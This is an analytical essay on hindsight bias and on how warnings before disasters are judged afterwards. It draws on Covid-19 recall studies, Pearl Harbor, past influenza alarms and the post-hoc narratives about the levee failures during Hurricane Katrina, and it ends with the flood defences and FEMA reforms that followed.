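Fischhoff reports in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. Helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might work better. Documents written before a disaster are valuable for this if the reader also looks at those that turned out to be wrong.

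### What people remembered of 2020

Memory is a poor substitute for such documents. On 15 March 2020, when the United States had 68 confirmed Covid-19 deaths, Herz, Kistler and colleagues asked Americans how strict the restrictions should be (*Hindsight Bias and Trust in Government*, 2022). The options ranged from none to a statewide lockdown and a ban on interstate travel. A month later, near the peak of the first wave, 805 of the same people tried to recall their answers and earned a 25-cent bonus for each one they got right. They also said what they now thought the government should have done in March.

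| | Average strictness, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| What people wanted on 15 March | 0.61 |
| What they remembered wanting, in mid-April | 0.70 |
| What they now thought right for 15 March | 0.76 |

In one month, participants' memories of their old opinions had moved three-fifths of the way towards their new ones. The researchers asked a random half for their current view first, which made the distortion larger. Trust in the government also fell further in that half, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

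In the summer of 2020, Giroux, Derksen and colleagues (*Hindsight Bias and COVID-19*, 2022) asked Canadians and Americans to estimate how many cases and deaths six countries would have two months later. After the two months, participants saw the real numbers and tried to recall their estimates. The 175 people in the analysis remembered estimates closer to the real numbers than the ones they had given. A programming error had removed the comparison questions, which asked people to recall their estimates without seeing the real numbers, so part of the shift may come from people who had forgotten their estimates and guessed near the number on the screen.

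The same people did not claim to have known all along. On a scale from −3.5 for unforeseeable to +3.5 for foreseeable, they rated the pandemic −1.21 on average at first and −1.04 two months later. Giroux and colleagues note that people may call a painful outcome unforeseeable to avoid blame. Officials who say nobody could have known have the same motive, so hindsight can distort the record in their favour too. But the first ratings date from several months into the pandemic, so they cannot show what anyone would have said in 2019.

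Political attitudes also affect recall. In the international studies covered by CIDRAP's *Partial recall*, people's memories of how dangerous they had once considered Covid-19 depended on their attitude to vaccination. Paying for accurate answers reduced the distortion, which suggests that some people could remember better when they had a reason to.

### Signals and noise

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter had made a related argument in her 1962 book about Japan's 1941 attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. Americans had intelligence that Pearl Harbor might be a target, but History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts that other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had made the country less vigilant, and planners doubted that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. In a passage that Fischhoff quotes, Wohlstetter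 wrote, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Before the attack, analysts could not pick out the true signals from the mass of misleading information, which she called "noise".

Her argument fits the canal walls well. The 1985 test report, the dredging consultant's letter and the contractor's complaint lay among decades of engineering records, and each could be explained innocently. Her argument partly fits the bat coronaviruses too, because a health ministry heard about them alongside Nipah, Ebola and several kinds of influenza.

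The noise explanation fits the general danger to New Orleans badly. The city was already on the FEMA director's short list of worries. No enemy was concealing the threat, as Japan had before Pearl Harbor, and the ground had been visibly sinking for decades. The British government likewise had a pandemic at the top of its list of risks. Noise can excuse officials for missing a particular virus or a weak layer of clay, but hardly for lacking buses and masks.

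Wohlstetter wanted leaders to accept uncertainty and make plans that work despite it. She did not conclude that surprise excuses them. In the foreword to her book, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people fail to rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", which is usually too late (excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, turned this advice into a calculation. Their model helps an analyst choose between alerting a leader now and waiting for more information. The analyst updates the probability of an attack with each new signal, then weighs the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a late warning. When they applied the model to 1941, the radio silence of the Japanese fleet was informative. The probability of each possible attack remained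 fairly low, but the potential losses were so large that the calculation could still have helped American leaders. The weakness of the exercise is that Blum and Paté-Cornell already knew which fleet's silence mattered.

### Alarms that came to little

Officials who remembered earlier serious alarms from influenza experts had some reason to be cautious about new ones. Early in 1976 a new swine influenza spread among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Because it resembled the virus of 1918, President Gerald Ford began a campaign to vaccinate every American. The virus never spread beyond the base, but more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government stopped the campaign. Doctors had linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, at a rate of roughly one extra case per 100,000 people.

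In 2005 health officials feared a pandemic of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about half the people known to have caught it. David Nabarro, who coordinated the United Nations' response, said a pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. No H5N1 pandemic followed, because the virus did not evolve to spread easily between people.

The 2009 pandemic was milder than governments had planned for, and many had vaccine left over. Critics at the Council of Europe accused WHO of exaggerating the danger and of being too close to drug companies. Outside experts who reviewed WHO's conduct found mistakes but no evidence of commercial influence. Whether 2009 was a false alarm also depends partly on how researchers count deaths. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500, while a 2012 study estimated between about 150,000 and 575,000 in the first year.

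Only the 1976 alarm led to a precaution that clearly did more harm than good. Fear of H5N1 encouraged governments to buy masks and antiviral drugs and to write plans, some of which would have been useful in any pandemic. But a health minister in January 2020 could look back on three influenza alarms in which the worst had not happened, and memories of 2009 had strongly shaped British officials' expectations in Exercise Cygnus.

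### Fifty warnings, two disasters

Suppose officials receive 50 credible warnings, each about a different disaster, and two come true. After each of those two disasters, reporters search the files and find a warning that somebody ignored, however weak it looked when it arrived. If nothing set the two correct warnings apart beforehand, each of the 50 had only a 4 percent chance of being right.

It would be a mistake to conclude that officials should have ignored all 50. If *p* is the probability of the disaster and *L* is the loss that a precaution would avert, the precaution is worth buying on average when:

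cost < *p* × *L*

If a $10 billion loss has a 4 percent chance of happening, a precaution that would avert it is worth up to $400 million. The table shows what happens if officials apply the same policy to every warning.

| Policy | Total cost | Loss averted |
|---|---|---|
| A $100 million precaution for each of the 50 | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| A $1 billion precaution for each of the 50 | $50 billion | $20 billion |
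| A $10 million study of each, then a $1 billion precaution for the five that still look serious | $5.5 billion | $20 billion |

Officials who follow the first policy will save $15 billion even though 48 of their 50 precautions will prove unnecessary, and critics will be able to point to those 48.

The last policy works because the studies raise the probability that each remaining warning is correct. If they rule out 45 warnings and leave five, including both correct ones, each of the five has a 40 percent chance of coming true, and a $1 billion precaution is well worth its cost. Real studies make mistakes, and some disasters leave no time for them. But a small probability is often a better reason to find out more than to do nothing. Taking more soil samples along the 17th Street Canal would have been one such study.

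In practice, *p* and *L* are both uncertain, and the cost has to include side effects and the loss of public trust after a false alarm. The 1976 campaign might have passed the test early on, when making the vaccine was a reasonable precaution. Giving it to tens of millions of people before the virus had reappeared was much harder to justify. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, argued that year for storing the swine flu vaccine until there was a second outbreak.

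### Was Covid-19 a failure of prediction?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander applied similar reasoning to the early weeks of Covid-19 in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Slate Star Codex, April 2020). He conceded that the best forecasters had missed the pandemic. On 20 February, the "superforecasters" whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had selected for their accuracy gave a 3 percent chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, and there were. The American stock market reached a record high on 12 February and did not begin its steepest fall until mid-March. Alexander concluded that the scale of the outbreak was very hard to predict in mid-February.

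He complained that people had treated "probably not a disaster" as "no need to act". Journalists who reassured their readers should have asked experts how confident they were and, if the answer was 90 percent, focused on the remaining 10 percent. A 10 percent chance of a pandemic with Covid-19's eventual 22.1 million excess deaths means an expected 2.2 million deaths, enough to justify a good deal of preparation. The forecaster Liptay made the same point to the online magazine UnHerd, saying governments should prepare for an outcome bad enough that there is a 95 percent chance of a better one.

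Alexander cites people who gave good advice without making good predictions. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote on 6 February that the virus probably would not become a nightmare pandemic but might, and that officials should stop telling people not to worry. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci also urged people to prepare that month. She had given a similar warning about Ebola in 2014, citing an official projection of a million cases, but there were about 30,000. Alexander does not fault her for this, partly because such warnings may have helped to contain the outbreak.

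The superforecasters gave a 3 percent chance of 200,000 cases within a month, which is weaker evidence than it seems that the pandemic surprised them. China had already reported more than 70,000 cases, so the question was mainly about how fast the virus would spread. Someone could have thought it unlikely that cases would rise that quickly and still expected a slower pandemic. If the superforecasters did, they misjudged the timing, which is what people find hardest to foresee.

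Alexander's examples are also affected by hindsight, because he chose them in April, after everyone knew which advice had been good. People who prepare for every alarm will look wise when one turns out to be real. To judge them fairly, we would need to count their other alarms and consider what people would have given up by acting on them.

The argument is also much stronger for some precautions than for others. If a pandemic has a 10 percent chance of happening, a precaution is worth taking only if it would avert a loss more than ten times its cost. Ordering tests and masks in early February easily met that standard. Alexander thought that "tough measures" such as quarantine and social distancing did too. That is plausible for a few weeks of cancelled gatherings, but a government that closed its schools and businesses whenever the chance of a pandemic reached 10 percent would close them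 about ten times for each pandemic that occurred.

### Can anyone recognise a sound warning beforehand?

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R. P. Eddy tried to answer this question in *Warnings* (2017). They studied experts who correctly predicted disasters but were ignored, and called them Cassandras, after the prophetess of Greek myth. Their cases include Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Clarke explains in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* that they used these cases to build a template, the "Cassandra Coefficient". They then applied it to possible future dangers, including pandemic disease, artificial intelligence, gene editing and asteroid impacts.

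The template has four groups of criteria, which Clarke listed for Big Think. Some help to judge whether a warning is right, while others only explain why people might ignore it.

| Criteria | What Clarke and Eddy look at | Does it help to show that the warning is right? |
|---|---|---|
| The warner | Expertise, data, willingness to let others test the claim | Yes, if qualified people have really tried |
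| The decision makers | Ideology, existing agendas, lack of time | No |
| The issue | Its size, and whether it has happened before | Very little |
| The critics | What they say and what they fail to answer | Yes, if they address the data |

According to MIT News, Clarke calls ignoring a danger because it has never happened "first occurrence syndrome". People do think this way, but most things that have never happened do not happen the following year either. The term also does not describe New Orleans or pandemics very well, since Hurricane Betsy had flooded the city in 1965 and influenza had killed tens of millions of people in 1918.

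The larger problem is that Clarke and Eddy built the template from warnings that came true. To find out whether a trait identifies good warnings, they would also have to know how many bad ones share it. In the example of 50 warnings, suppose that both correct ones came from an expert with data whom officials ignored:

| False warnings with the same trait | Chance that a warning with the trait is right |
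|---|---|
| All 48 | 4% |
| 24 | 8% |
| 4 | 33% |

No one can tell from the two successes alone which row is true. Ralph Gonzalez, a reader of The Pennsylvania Gazette, raised a similar objection in a comment under Clarke's article. He wrote that he could predict an economic slump in every major city in the world, be right about a few, and still deserve no attention.

The swine flu alarm of 1976, which proved false, is the kind of case the template needed. Respected virologists with laboratory evidence raised it, and the disease had already spread between soldiers. By the criteria for the warner, it looked as sound as many warnings that came true. It differed from a Cassandra's warning mainly in that the president heeded it.

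Clarke and Eddy's Katrina case shows how generously people can judge a prediction's success. Their Cassandra, Ivor van Heerden, a scientist at Louisiana State University, concluded before 2005 that the levees could not withstand a storm like Katrina. Clarke writes that events proved him right in the public's eyes. He was right that the city would flood, and that was reason enough to act. But the walls on the 17th Street and London Avenue canals failed in water that they should have withstood. Clarke's short account does not distinguish that danger from the danger of a storm too powerful for the design.

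Bayesian Investor, in *Book review* (2018), judged that Clarke and Eddy were better than average at choosing which warnings to investigate but had not managed to explain how they did it. That seems fair. Garber (2017), in a review also titled *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, describes their subjects as respected experts who predict dire consequences unless people take specific actions. Naming a specific action makes a warning more useful, because officials can work out what the action would cost, but it does not make the warning more likely to be true.

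Willingness to be tested is the most promising of the criteria. Clarke says Cassandras typically hand their data to other experts and ask them to find the mistake. Cranks make the same offer, so it matters more whether anyone competent accepts it. When the Corps disputed the flood risk that the *Times-Picayune*'s engineer had calculated in 2002, officials could have asked a third engineer to settle the disagreement before a hurricane struck.

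## What stories were told afterwards, and what did they change?

People began explaining the flooding of New Orleans before the water had gone down. Some said nobody had expected it, and others said everyone had. Some blamed opponents of a better plan, while others argued over whether nature or engineers had caused the disaster. Each is a post-hoc narrative, an account, built after the event, of what caused it, who knew and who is to blame. Congress, judges and engineers acted on these accounts, including the ones that turned out to be wrong.

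### "Nobody expected it"

On 1 September 2005, three days after landfall, President George W. Bush told a television interviewer, "I don't think anybody anticipated the breach of the levees." In Salon's (2005) version of the quote, he added that people had anticipated a serious storm. Two days later, Michael Chertoff, the homeland security secretary, went further, saying the combination of catastrophes had exceeded the planners' foresight "and maybe anybody's foresight" (quoted in The Lens, *Myths surrounding Katrina still flow from reporters, politicians after 10 years*).

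Taken literally, Bush's statement was false. Hurricane Betsy had breached levees in 1965. *A Failure of Initiative*, a House committee's February 2006 report, quotes an August 2000 Corps plan for draining the city after a hurricane. The plan described severe erosion of the levees "and perhaps complete breaches". The day before landfall, Mayor Ray Nagin told reporters that the surge would probably topple the levee system.

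However, in the Corps plan, breaches came only after a Category 4 or 5 storm had sent water over the top. Hardly anyone expected walls to give way before water went over them. Mark Schleifstein, who co-wrote the newspaper series of 2002, said later that "we never imagined what we saw during Katrina", according to HuffPost. A member of the city's executive staff told PBS that the models they used showed overtopping, and that the evacuation plan never covered levees breaking in seven places. So Bush was wrong about breaches in general but nearly right about how the canal walls failed.

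Bush defended the remark differently. On 12 September, he said it had referred to the relief people felt once the storm had passed, when many thought the city had "dodged a bullet" (Greene, 2005, *Bush Tours Flood-Ravaged New Orleans*). People did feel that relief. Nelson (2015), in *Myths of Katrina*, recalls evacuating to Houston and finding the news at noon on Monday so cheerful that the family packed for the drive home. Shortly after noon that day, Governor Kathleen Blanco told a disaster briefing, "I think we have not breached the levee" (The New York Sun, *Video Shows Blanco's Assurances on Levees*).

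But this explanation covers only part of a day, because at 10:30 that night a report of a quarter-mile breach went to the White House Situation Room, according to CBS News' *La. Governor Passes Blame*. The explanation also addresses what people believed just after the storm rather than what they had expected before it. Bush conceded the original point when he added, "Of course there were plans in case a levee had been breached."

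The remark led critics to look for documents that contradicted it. In January, Salon's *A hole in the president's Katrina defense* (2006) compared it with the newly disclosed Homeland Security analysis that, hours before landfall, had warned the White House of breaching. In March the Associated Press obtained video of a briefing on 28 August and reported that officials had warned Bush the storm could breach the levees. Two days later the AP clarified that the warning had concerned water running over the levees. CBS News' *CBSNews.com Clarifies Levees Story* argued that the difference was unimportant, because a levee that water flows over has failed in its purpose. That argument is reasonable for evacuation planning, but the difference matters when designing a floodwall.

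Both sides used the same evidence. On 29 August, FEMA's director said that Bush was asking about reports of breaches. The White House's *Setting the Record Straight* (2006) cited this to show that the president was engaged. The advocacy group Media Matters (2006) cited Bush's concern about breaches that day to dispute the claim that he had been warned only of overtopping. Bush's question shows only that reports of breaches were circulating while the storm was passing.

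Governor Blanco seems never to have claimed that the flooding was unforeseeable, but came closest to it when discussing buses. "Nobody wrote the book before all this occurred," Blanco said in Frontline's *What Went Wrong in New Orleans*, a set of interviews from November 2005. Officials had started writing the plan at the transport workshop in July and had finished less than a tenth of it, so the excuse was accurate about the plan but not about what officials knew.

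President Donald Trump made a similar claim about Covid-19 at a White House briefing on 19 March 2020, saying that nobody had known there would be a pandemic of such proportions. Although nobody had known when a pandemic would come or which virus would cause it, the government had rehearsed a severe one seven months earlier in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. *The New York Times* published the exercise's draft findings the day Trump spoke.

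### Did a lawsuit stop the sea barrier?

According to Freeman (2015), in *The Corps Gets More Blame for Katrina Flooding*, Bush's defenders argued that environmentalists had prevented the Corps from building the defences it wanted. A front-page story in the *Los Angeles Times* made much the same argument about the Barrier Plan, the Corps's original scheme for gates at the entrances to Lake Pontchartrain.

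Rogers and colleagues recount that a small group led by Luke Fontana did sue in 1976, over the Corps's study of the plan's environmental effects. The final study was four typewritten pages long, and its biological analysis relied on a single telephone call to a marine biologist. Judge Charles Schwartz halted the work until the Corps produced a proper study, and wrote that the project could then proceed. The Corps never returned to court with such a study. In 1980 it concluded that higher levees would cost less, do less environmental damage and be more acceptable to local people.

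Two law professors, Thomas McGarity and Douglas Kysar, examined this history in 2006 as an example of the hazards of hindsight. According to Rogers and colleagues' summary, they found that many people opposed the barrier for their own reasons, including residents outside it who feared it would make their floods deeper. New design requirements and delays were also raising the cost.

The lawsuit still played a part. Robert Verchick, a legal scholar who later headed the organisation that published Freeman's article, accepts that the suit gave the barrier's opponents time and information. But the Corps could have written a better study if it had thought the barrier much safer, and Rogers and colleagues found no sign in the records that it thought so. The story of the blocked barrier assumes that engineers in 1980 knew what people learned in 2005. It also cannot explain why the canal walls broke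 under less water than their designers had allowed for.

### Did the Orleans Levee Board force worse walls on the Corps?

A similar accusation against local officials came from a more authoritative source, the 2006 report of the Independent Levee Investigation Team. The report stated that the Corps had tried for years to get permission for gates at the mouths of the three drainage canals. "Dysfunctional interaction" between the Orleans Levee Board, which maintained the levees, and the city's water board had supposedly prevented this, so the Corps had to line the canals with walls.

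Raymond Seed, one of the team's leaders, had already told congressional investigators that the two local bodies "don't get along", and *A Failure of Initiative* printed the story as an example of divided responsibility. Corps officials repeated the story for years. In December 2007, a Corps general told an environmental coalition that the Corps had proposed gates and "local citizens said no".

In 2015 Seed and J. David Rogers, another leader of the 2006 investigation, withdrew the accusation in a paper with Paul Kemp and H. J. Bosworth. They had interviewed people involved in the decision and read minutes of the Levee Board's meetings, including those of its engineering committee, which the 2006 team did not have. In a university news item, *New Orleans' levee system failure after Katrina has mistaken culprit* (Ehrhard, 2015), Rogers called the minutes from January 1988 to December 1991 crucial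 for working out "what people were thinking at the time".

| Canal | What the Corps recommended | Cost of walls compared with gates |
|---|---|---|
| 17th Street | Walls | About the same |
| London Avenue | Gates | 3 times as much |
| Orleans Avenue | Gates | 5 times as much |

The Corps itself had recommended walls for the 17th Street Canal. Walls cost about as much as gates there, partly because the new rules based on the 1985 wall test allowed shorter steel piles. On the other two canals, the Corps preferred gates because they were cheaper, and it apparently considered gates and walls equally effective.

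The board also had engineering reasons for wanting walls. It worried about rainwater because the proposed gates had no pumps beside them. The gate design was also untested, and a model had failed in a demonstration that board members attended. A 1990 briefing paper by the board's lobbyist, Bruce Feingerts, warned that water overtopping the old canal levees could flood 56,000 residents.

The minutes also undermine a *Los Angeles Times* story from Christmas Day 2005, which described "a deft behind-the-scenes maneuver" in Congress that had annoyed the Corps's engineers. Corps staff attended nearly all the meetings where the board discussed its preference, and they knew it was paying Feingerts to lobby for walls.

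Even with this correction, the board's choice may still have made a difference. Congress ordered walls on the London Avenue Canal because the board had asked for them, and those walls broke in two places. Rogers and colleagues argue that gates without pumps might not have kept the city dry either, but they offer no calculation. Their evidence strongly supports the narrower claim that the board did not knowingly force a less safe plan on engineers who objected.

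One of the four, Bosworth, had an obvious interest in the result. *Levee Exhibition with Photos* names Bosworth as research director of Levees.org, a campaign group that holds the Corps responsible for the flood. The four's paper also thanks Sandy Rosenthal, the group's founder, for research, and Levees.org calls it a "watershed" in its list *Major levee failure investigations after Hurricane Katrina*. But the same list notes that Woolley and Shabman had reported in 2008 that the Corps chose the walls for the 17th Street Canal, and the Corps had commissioned their history. Seed and Rogers were also contradicting their own earlier work, and researchers rarely do that for a client.

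By then, the original story had already changed policy. Congress had told Louisiana to create a single agency to deal with the Corps, and voters had merged the levee boards around New Orleans into two authorities whose members needed expertise in fields such as engineering. Rogers and colleagues think few people would call that a bad reform, though they found no evidence that the old board's conduct had caused the breaches. The reform could also be justified without blaming the old board for the breaches. Senator Susan Collins had complained in 2005 that the only qualification for looking after the levees was living in Louisiana.

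Blaming local officials also threatened to delay repairs. Government Executive's *Louisiana governor blames Katrina failures on levees* (2005) reports that in December 2005, Representative Henry Bonilla of Texas suggested that poor local maintenance might be part of the problem. Bonilla said Congress might be unwilling to pay for more work without assurances that local officials would maintain it. Rogers and colleagues later found no documented evidence that poor maintenance had played a role in the canal failures.

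The correction also did not reach everyone who had heard the accusation. *Hurricane Pam Exercise* (Garcia, 2017) repeats the 2006 finding as fact, two years after its withdrawal.

### Natural disaster or engineering failure?

In February 2006 the governors of Mississippi and Louisiana appeared together at a Senate committee hearing. Haley Barbour of Mississippi called Katrina the worst natural disaster in the nation's history. Kathleen Blanco of Louisiana said that in her state the failure of the federal levees had "eclipsed Katrina". Each description fitted the speaker's own state. The highest surge hit the Mississippi coast, which had no comparable defences, whereas central New Orleans flooded because floodwalls broke at water levels they should have withstood.

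Whether the flooding is called overtopping or a breach matters even when some overtopping is certain. As Nelson explains, water stops flowing over an intact levee once the surge drops below the top. If the levee breaks open below the normal water level, water keeps flowing until it is equally high on both sides. Nelson concludes that Katrina would not have been an overwhelming storm for New Orleans if the defences had held. This slightly overstates the case, because the surge east of the city overtopped the levees and flooded most of the populated part of St. Bernard Parish.

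President Bush had insisted from the start that Katrina was a natural disaster. "Nine-eleven was a manmade attack, this was a natural disaster," he said in the interview reported in ABC News' *Bush Says Focus Must Be on People* (2005). Governor Blanco replied to this view in her testimony to Congress, saying, "The levees failing was a man-made disaster" (Annis, 2005, *Excerpts from Governor's testimony before Congress*). If the levees had held, she argued, people would have walked home from the Superdome, the stadium where many had taken shelter.

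Blanco's version was closer to the engineers' findings, but it also gave her an answer to House Republicans, who were asking why the order to evacuate New Orleans had come so late. She could point to a failed federal levee. Blanco claimed that 68,000 people would have died without the evacuation. That is close to the projections from the Hurricane Pam exercise, but those were for a different, slower storm. In her prepared statement for the Senate, Blanco (2006) compared the levees to a worn-out 1965 Chevrolet, but the canal walls dated from 1993 to 1999 and failed because of their design, not their age.

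The American Society of Civil Engineers became part of the argument in 2007. At the request of the head of the Corps, it had convened a panel of outside experts to check the work of IPET, the Corps's own investigation. The panel's report estimated that nearly two-thirds of the deaths could have been avoided if the walls had held and the pumps had worked. The society's press release instead emphasized that rain and overtopping alone would still have caused severe flooding and the worst losses New Orleans had ever known. Levees.org and Seed accused the society of playing down the Corps's mistakes.

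Both statements could be true. By Blanco's count, Katrina killed 1,100 people in Louisiana. A third of that is more than 360, compared with 81 deaths in Hurricane Betsy. The objection to the press release is that someone who read only that the city would have flooded anyway might conclude that the failed walls hardly mattered, which was not what the panel had found.

The label made little difference in court. In January 2008 Judge Stanwood Duval held the Corps responsible for the collapse of the walls on the 17th Street and London Avenue canals, but dismissed the case because a 1928 law protects the federal government from claims over flood-control works. Lawyers had more success at first with claims over a shipping channel east of the city. Duval ruled in 2009 that the Corps's poor maintenance of the channel had caused flooding in St. Bernard Parish and the Lower Ninth Ward. An appeals court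 agreed in March 2012, then reversed itself six months later, ruling that the Corps was immune from claims over its discretionary decisions.

Property owners next argued that the government had in effect taken their land and owed them compensation. A federal judge agreed in 2015, but an appeals court overturned the decision in 2018.

The Levee Board had less to do with the walls' design, but its insurer did pay, settling a class action for $5 million in 2009. The civil engineers' panel put direct property damage from the three canal breaches at $27 billion or more, so the settlement was about two cents for every $100 of damage. Rogers and colleagues explain that an insurer that refuses such an offer risks a far larger bill, so the payment is poor evidence of guilt.

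The label had more influence on repairs. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Lieutenant General Carl Strock* (2006), the head of the Corps said that the canal walls had not been overtopped and had "failed through a different mechanism". The remedy would have been higher walls if an extraordinary storm had simply overwhelmed sound ones. The Corps was therefore installing temporary gates at the mouths of all three canals and expected to replace most of its other I-walls with sturdier T-walls over time. Strock also warned that another Katrina would still send water over some levees.

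The new gates brought back a problem that had worried the Levee Board, since rain might flood some streets if the gates were closed during a storm. The 17th Street Canal's pumping station could move about 10,500 cubic feet of water a second, but the temporary pumps at the gates could move only about 3,000. Strock expected permanent pumps to solve the problem in four or five years.

Some politicians instead concluded from the idea of a natural disaster that the city should not be there at all. Dennis Hastert, the speaker of the House, said it made no sense to spend billions rebuilding a city seven feet below sea level. According to The Lens, about half of the urban area was above sea level.

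### "Everyone knew and did nothing"

Journalists and official inquiries gave the main reply to Bush's claim of surprise. *A Failure of Initiative* calls it "a well-known and repeatedly documented fact" that a severe hurricane could flood New Orleans by overtopping or breaching its levees. Its evidence includes a November 2004 article by Shirley Laska of the University of New Orleans, who imagined that Hurricane Ivan had struck the city two months earlier. In her scenario, water pours over the lake levees and fills the city up to 20 feet deep, and many people who could have left have stayed.

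This account is right about the general danger, and it does not excuse officials for the missing buses. Its weakness is that the phrase "overtopping or breaching" groups overtopping, which almost every expert feared, with breaching, which few had considered. Laska and the designers of Pam described only overtopping.

Retelling tends to make old warnings seem more accurate than they were. The main Pam exercise took place 13 months before Katrina and involved no levee breaches. The summary of *Why We Under-Prepare for Hazards* places it "just weeks before" Katrina and describes the imaginary storm breaching the levees. These changes make Pam look like a prediction of what happened.

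Other versions leave out warnings that officials gave. On the Saturday before landfall, Blanco said on CNN that the surge could bring 15 to 20 feet of water into New Orleans and that people there would not survive it. Yet *Hurricane Katrina – Was Flooding Really a Surprise?*, a page from Louisiana State University's law school, states that no politician ever mentioned flooding when calling for evacuation. Its better point is that after 40 years of false alarms, politicians and residents had some reason to expect another lucky escape.

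Officials did prepare for Katrina, so the story that they did nothing is also wrong. After the traffic jams of Hurricane Ivan, Louisiana rewrote its evacuation plan so that both sides of the motorways carried traffic out of the region. By Blanco's figures, 1.3 million people left within 36 hours, more than 92 percent of the population. Officials had fixed the traffic problem they saw during Ivan but neglected people without cars.

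### Do inquiries help people learn?

Much of what is known about these warnings comes from inquiries with the power to demand documents. By December 2005 Louisiana had given the House committee more than 100,000 pages. The White House said it had supplied 450,000 documents, but legislators complained that it was withholding the chief of staff's emails. The committee also had to subpoena the defence secretary.

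An inquiry also has to publish before all the evidence is available. When the House committee reported in February 2006, at least four engineering investigations were still running. The committee acknowledged that nobody had yet established why the levees broke, but it still printed Seed's story about the gates. IPET avoided that mistake by concentrating on how the walls had failed, but as a result it only briefly explained why the Corps had built them. For another two years, readers who wanted to know who had chosen the walls had to rely on newspapers and the 2006 Berkeley-led report.

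Nelson suspects that early accounts last because people stop paying attention before corrections appear. This impression comes from more than 300 field trips to the breach sites with some 4,000 visitors, not from a study, but the history of the Levee Board story fits it.

Blame can also get in the way of learning. At the Senate hearing with the two governors, Senator Joseph Lieberman promised that the investigation was "not about getting anybody". But officials blamed others when they spoke to Frontline. FEMA's former director, Michael Brown, said that nobody in Louisiana had been setting priorities. Blanco said Brown had never shown any urgency. Nagin complained that only 200 to 250 National Guard troops had been in the city, although 2,500 had been promised at a briefing. Walter Maestri, emergency manager of neighbouring Jefferson Parish, said officials there had been told "a series of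 lies" about help being on its way.

Some of these complaints were useful because they could be checked. Leo Bosner, who worked in FEMA's operations centre, said Homeland Security staff interrupted the response to ask whether rescuers in one county had saved 312 people or 309. Brown also admitted waiting too long to hand the distribution of supplies to the military. Both accounts are more useful to planners than a general verdict that government failed at every level.

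Freeman suggests that the Corps could admit its errors because the law seemed to protect it from paying for them. If so, the immunity that denied flooded residents compensation may have helped engineers find out what went wrong. But it did not make the whole agency candid. IPET published its criticism of the walls in June 2006, and a year and a half later a Corps general was still telling audiences that local people had rejected the gates.

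## What has helped warnings lead to action, and what has been done since?

After both disasters, governments spent heavily and changed their rules to prevent a repeat. New Orleans now has much stronger flood defences. Reforms that depend on staff, yearly budgets and international agreement have lasted less well. FEMA has lost about a sixth of its workforce since 2025, and the treaty that countries negotiated because of Covid-19 is not yet in force.

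### New defences for New Orleans

Congress paid about $14.5 billion for new levees, floodwalls, gates and pumps around the city. A barrier nearly two miles long now blocks surges from Lake Borgne, to the east. Permanent gates stand at the mouths of the three drainage canals, each with its own pumps to remove rainwater when the gates are closed. The Orleans Levee Board had earlier objected that closed gates would trap that water.

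The Corps designed the system to hold back a surge with a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, or a 26 percent chance over 30 years. This is a lower nominal standard than that of the 1965 project, which was designed for a storm expected once every 200 to 300 years but never provided that protection. The new system's design is based on modern storm models, and its levees are armoured against erosion from overtopping.

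Hurricane Ida struck Louisiana on 29 August 2021, exactly 16 years after Katrina, with winds of 150 miles an hour. The new defences held, but this was only a partial test because the surge that reached them stayed well below the height they were built for. LaPlace, a town upriver and outside the defences, flooded. Ida also knocked out every transmission line supplying New Orleans, and heat during the power cut killed more people in the city than floodwater did.

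The ground under the levees is still sinking, and in 2019 the Corps gave public notice that the levees might fall below the 1 percent standard as early as 2023 unless it raised them. That was an improvement on the 1980s and 1990s, when its local office knew the levees were too low but apparently never formally told Congress.

### A law meant to prevent another Katrina

Congress rewrote FEMA's rules in the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006. The law bars the homeland security secretary from substantially reducing the agency's responsibilities or its ability to carry them out. The president must choose an administrator with knowledge of emergency management and at least five years of executive experience. FEMA must also write standard requests for other agencies' help in advance, so that staff don't have to draft them during a disaster.

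In August 2025, around the twentieth anniversary of Katrina, 192 current and former FEMA employees accused the government of breaking this law. In their letter, Stand Up for Science's *The FEMA Katrina Declaration*, they objected to a rule requiring Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, to personally review every contract, grant and mission worth more than $100,000. They blamed the rule for delays of up to 72 hours during deadly floods at Kerrville, Texas, that July. They also objected to the government transferring staff to immigration enforcement and ending a large grant programme for disaster prevention.

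Later findings support several of the signatories' complaints, though the signatories were not neutral. In December 2025 a federal judge ruled that FEMA had unlawfully ended the grant programme and tried to spend its $4 billion on other priorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *FEMA's Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful* (2025). The best evidence on staffing is *FEMA Workforce* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It found that more than 4,300 people left in fiscal year 2025, 55 percent more than the year before, out of an average workforce of 25,134. By 18 April 2026 the workforce had fallen to 20,968, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Declaration's figure of a one-third loss covers only full-time staff.

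FEMA also had fewer reserves to call on. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, FEMA officials told GAO that 240 employees from the Department of Homeland Security's surge force were available for the 2026 hurricane season, down from 600 in 2025.

FEMA had not checked whether a smaller agency would be adequate. It withdrew its strategic plan in 2025, and GAO found that it had cut jobs without analysing what staff it needed. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations but said FEMA would start on a new plan only after the Senate confirmed an administrator, and on the staffing analysis only once that plan had taken shape. In August 2026, two months into the hurricane season, the Senate confirmed Cameron Hamilton as the first permanent administrator of President Trump's second term (Frank, 2026, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed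 by Congress*).

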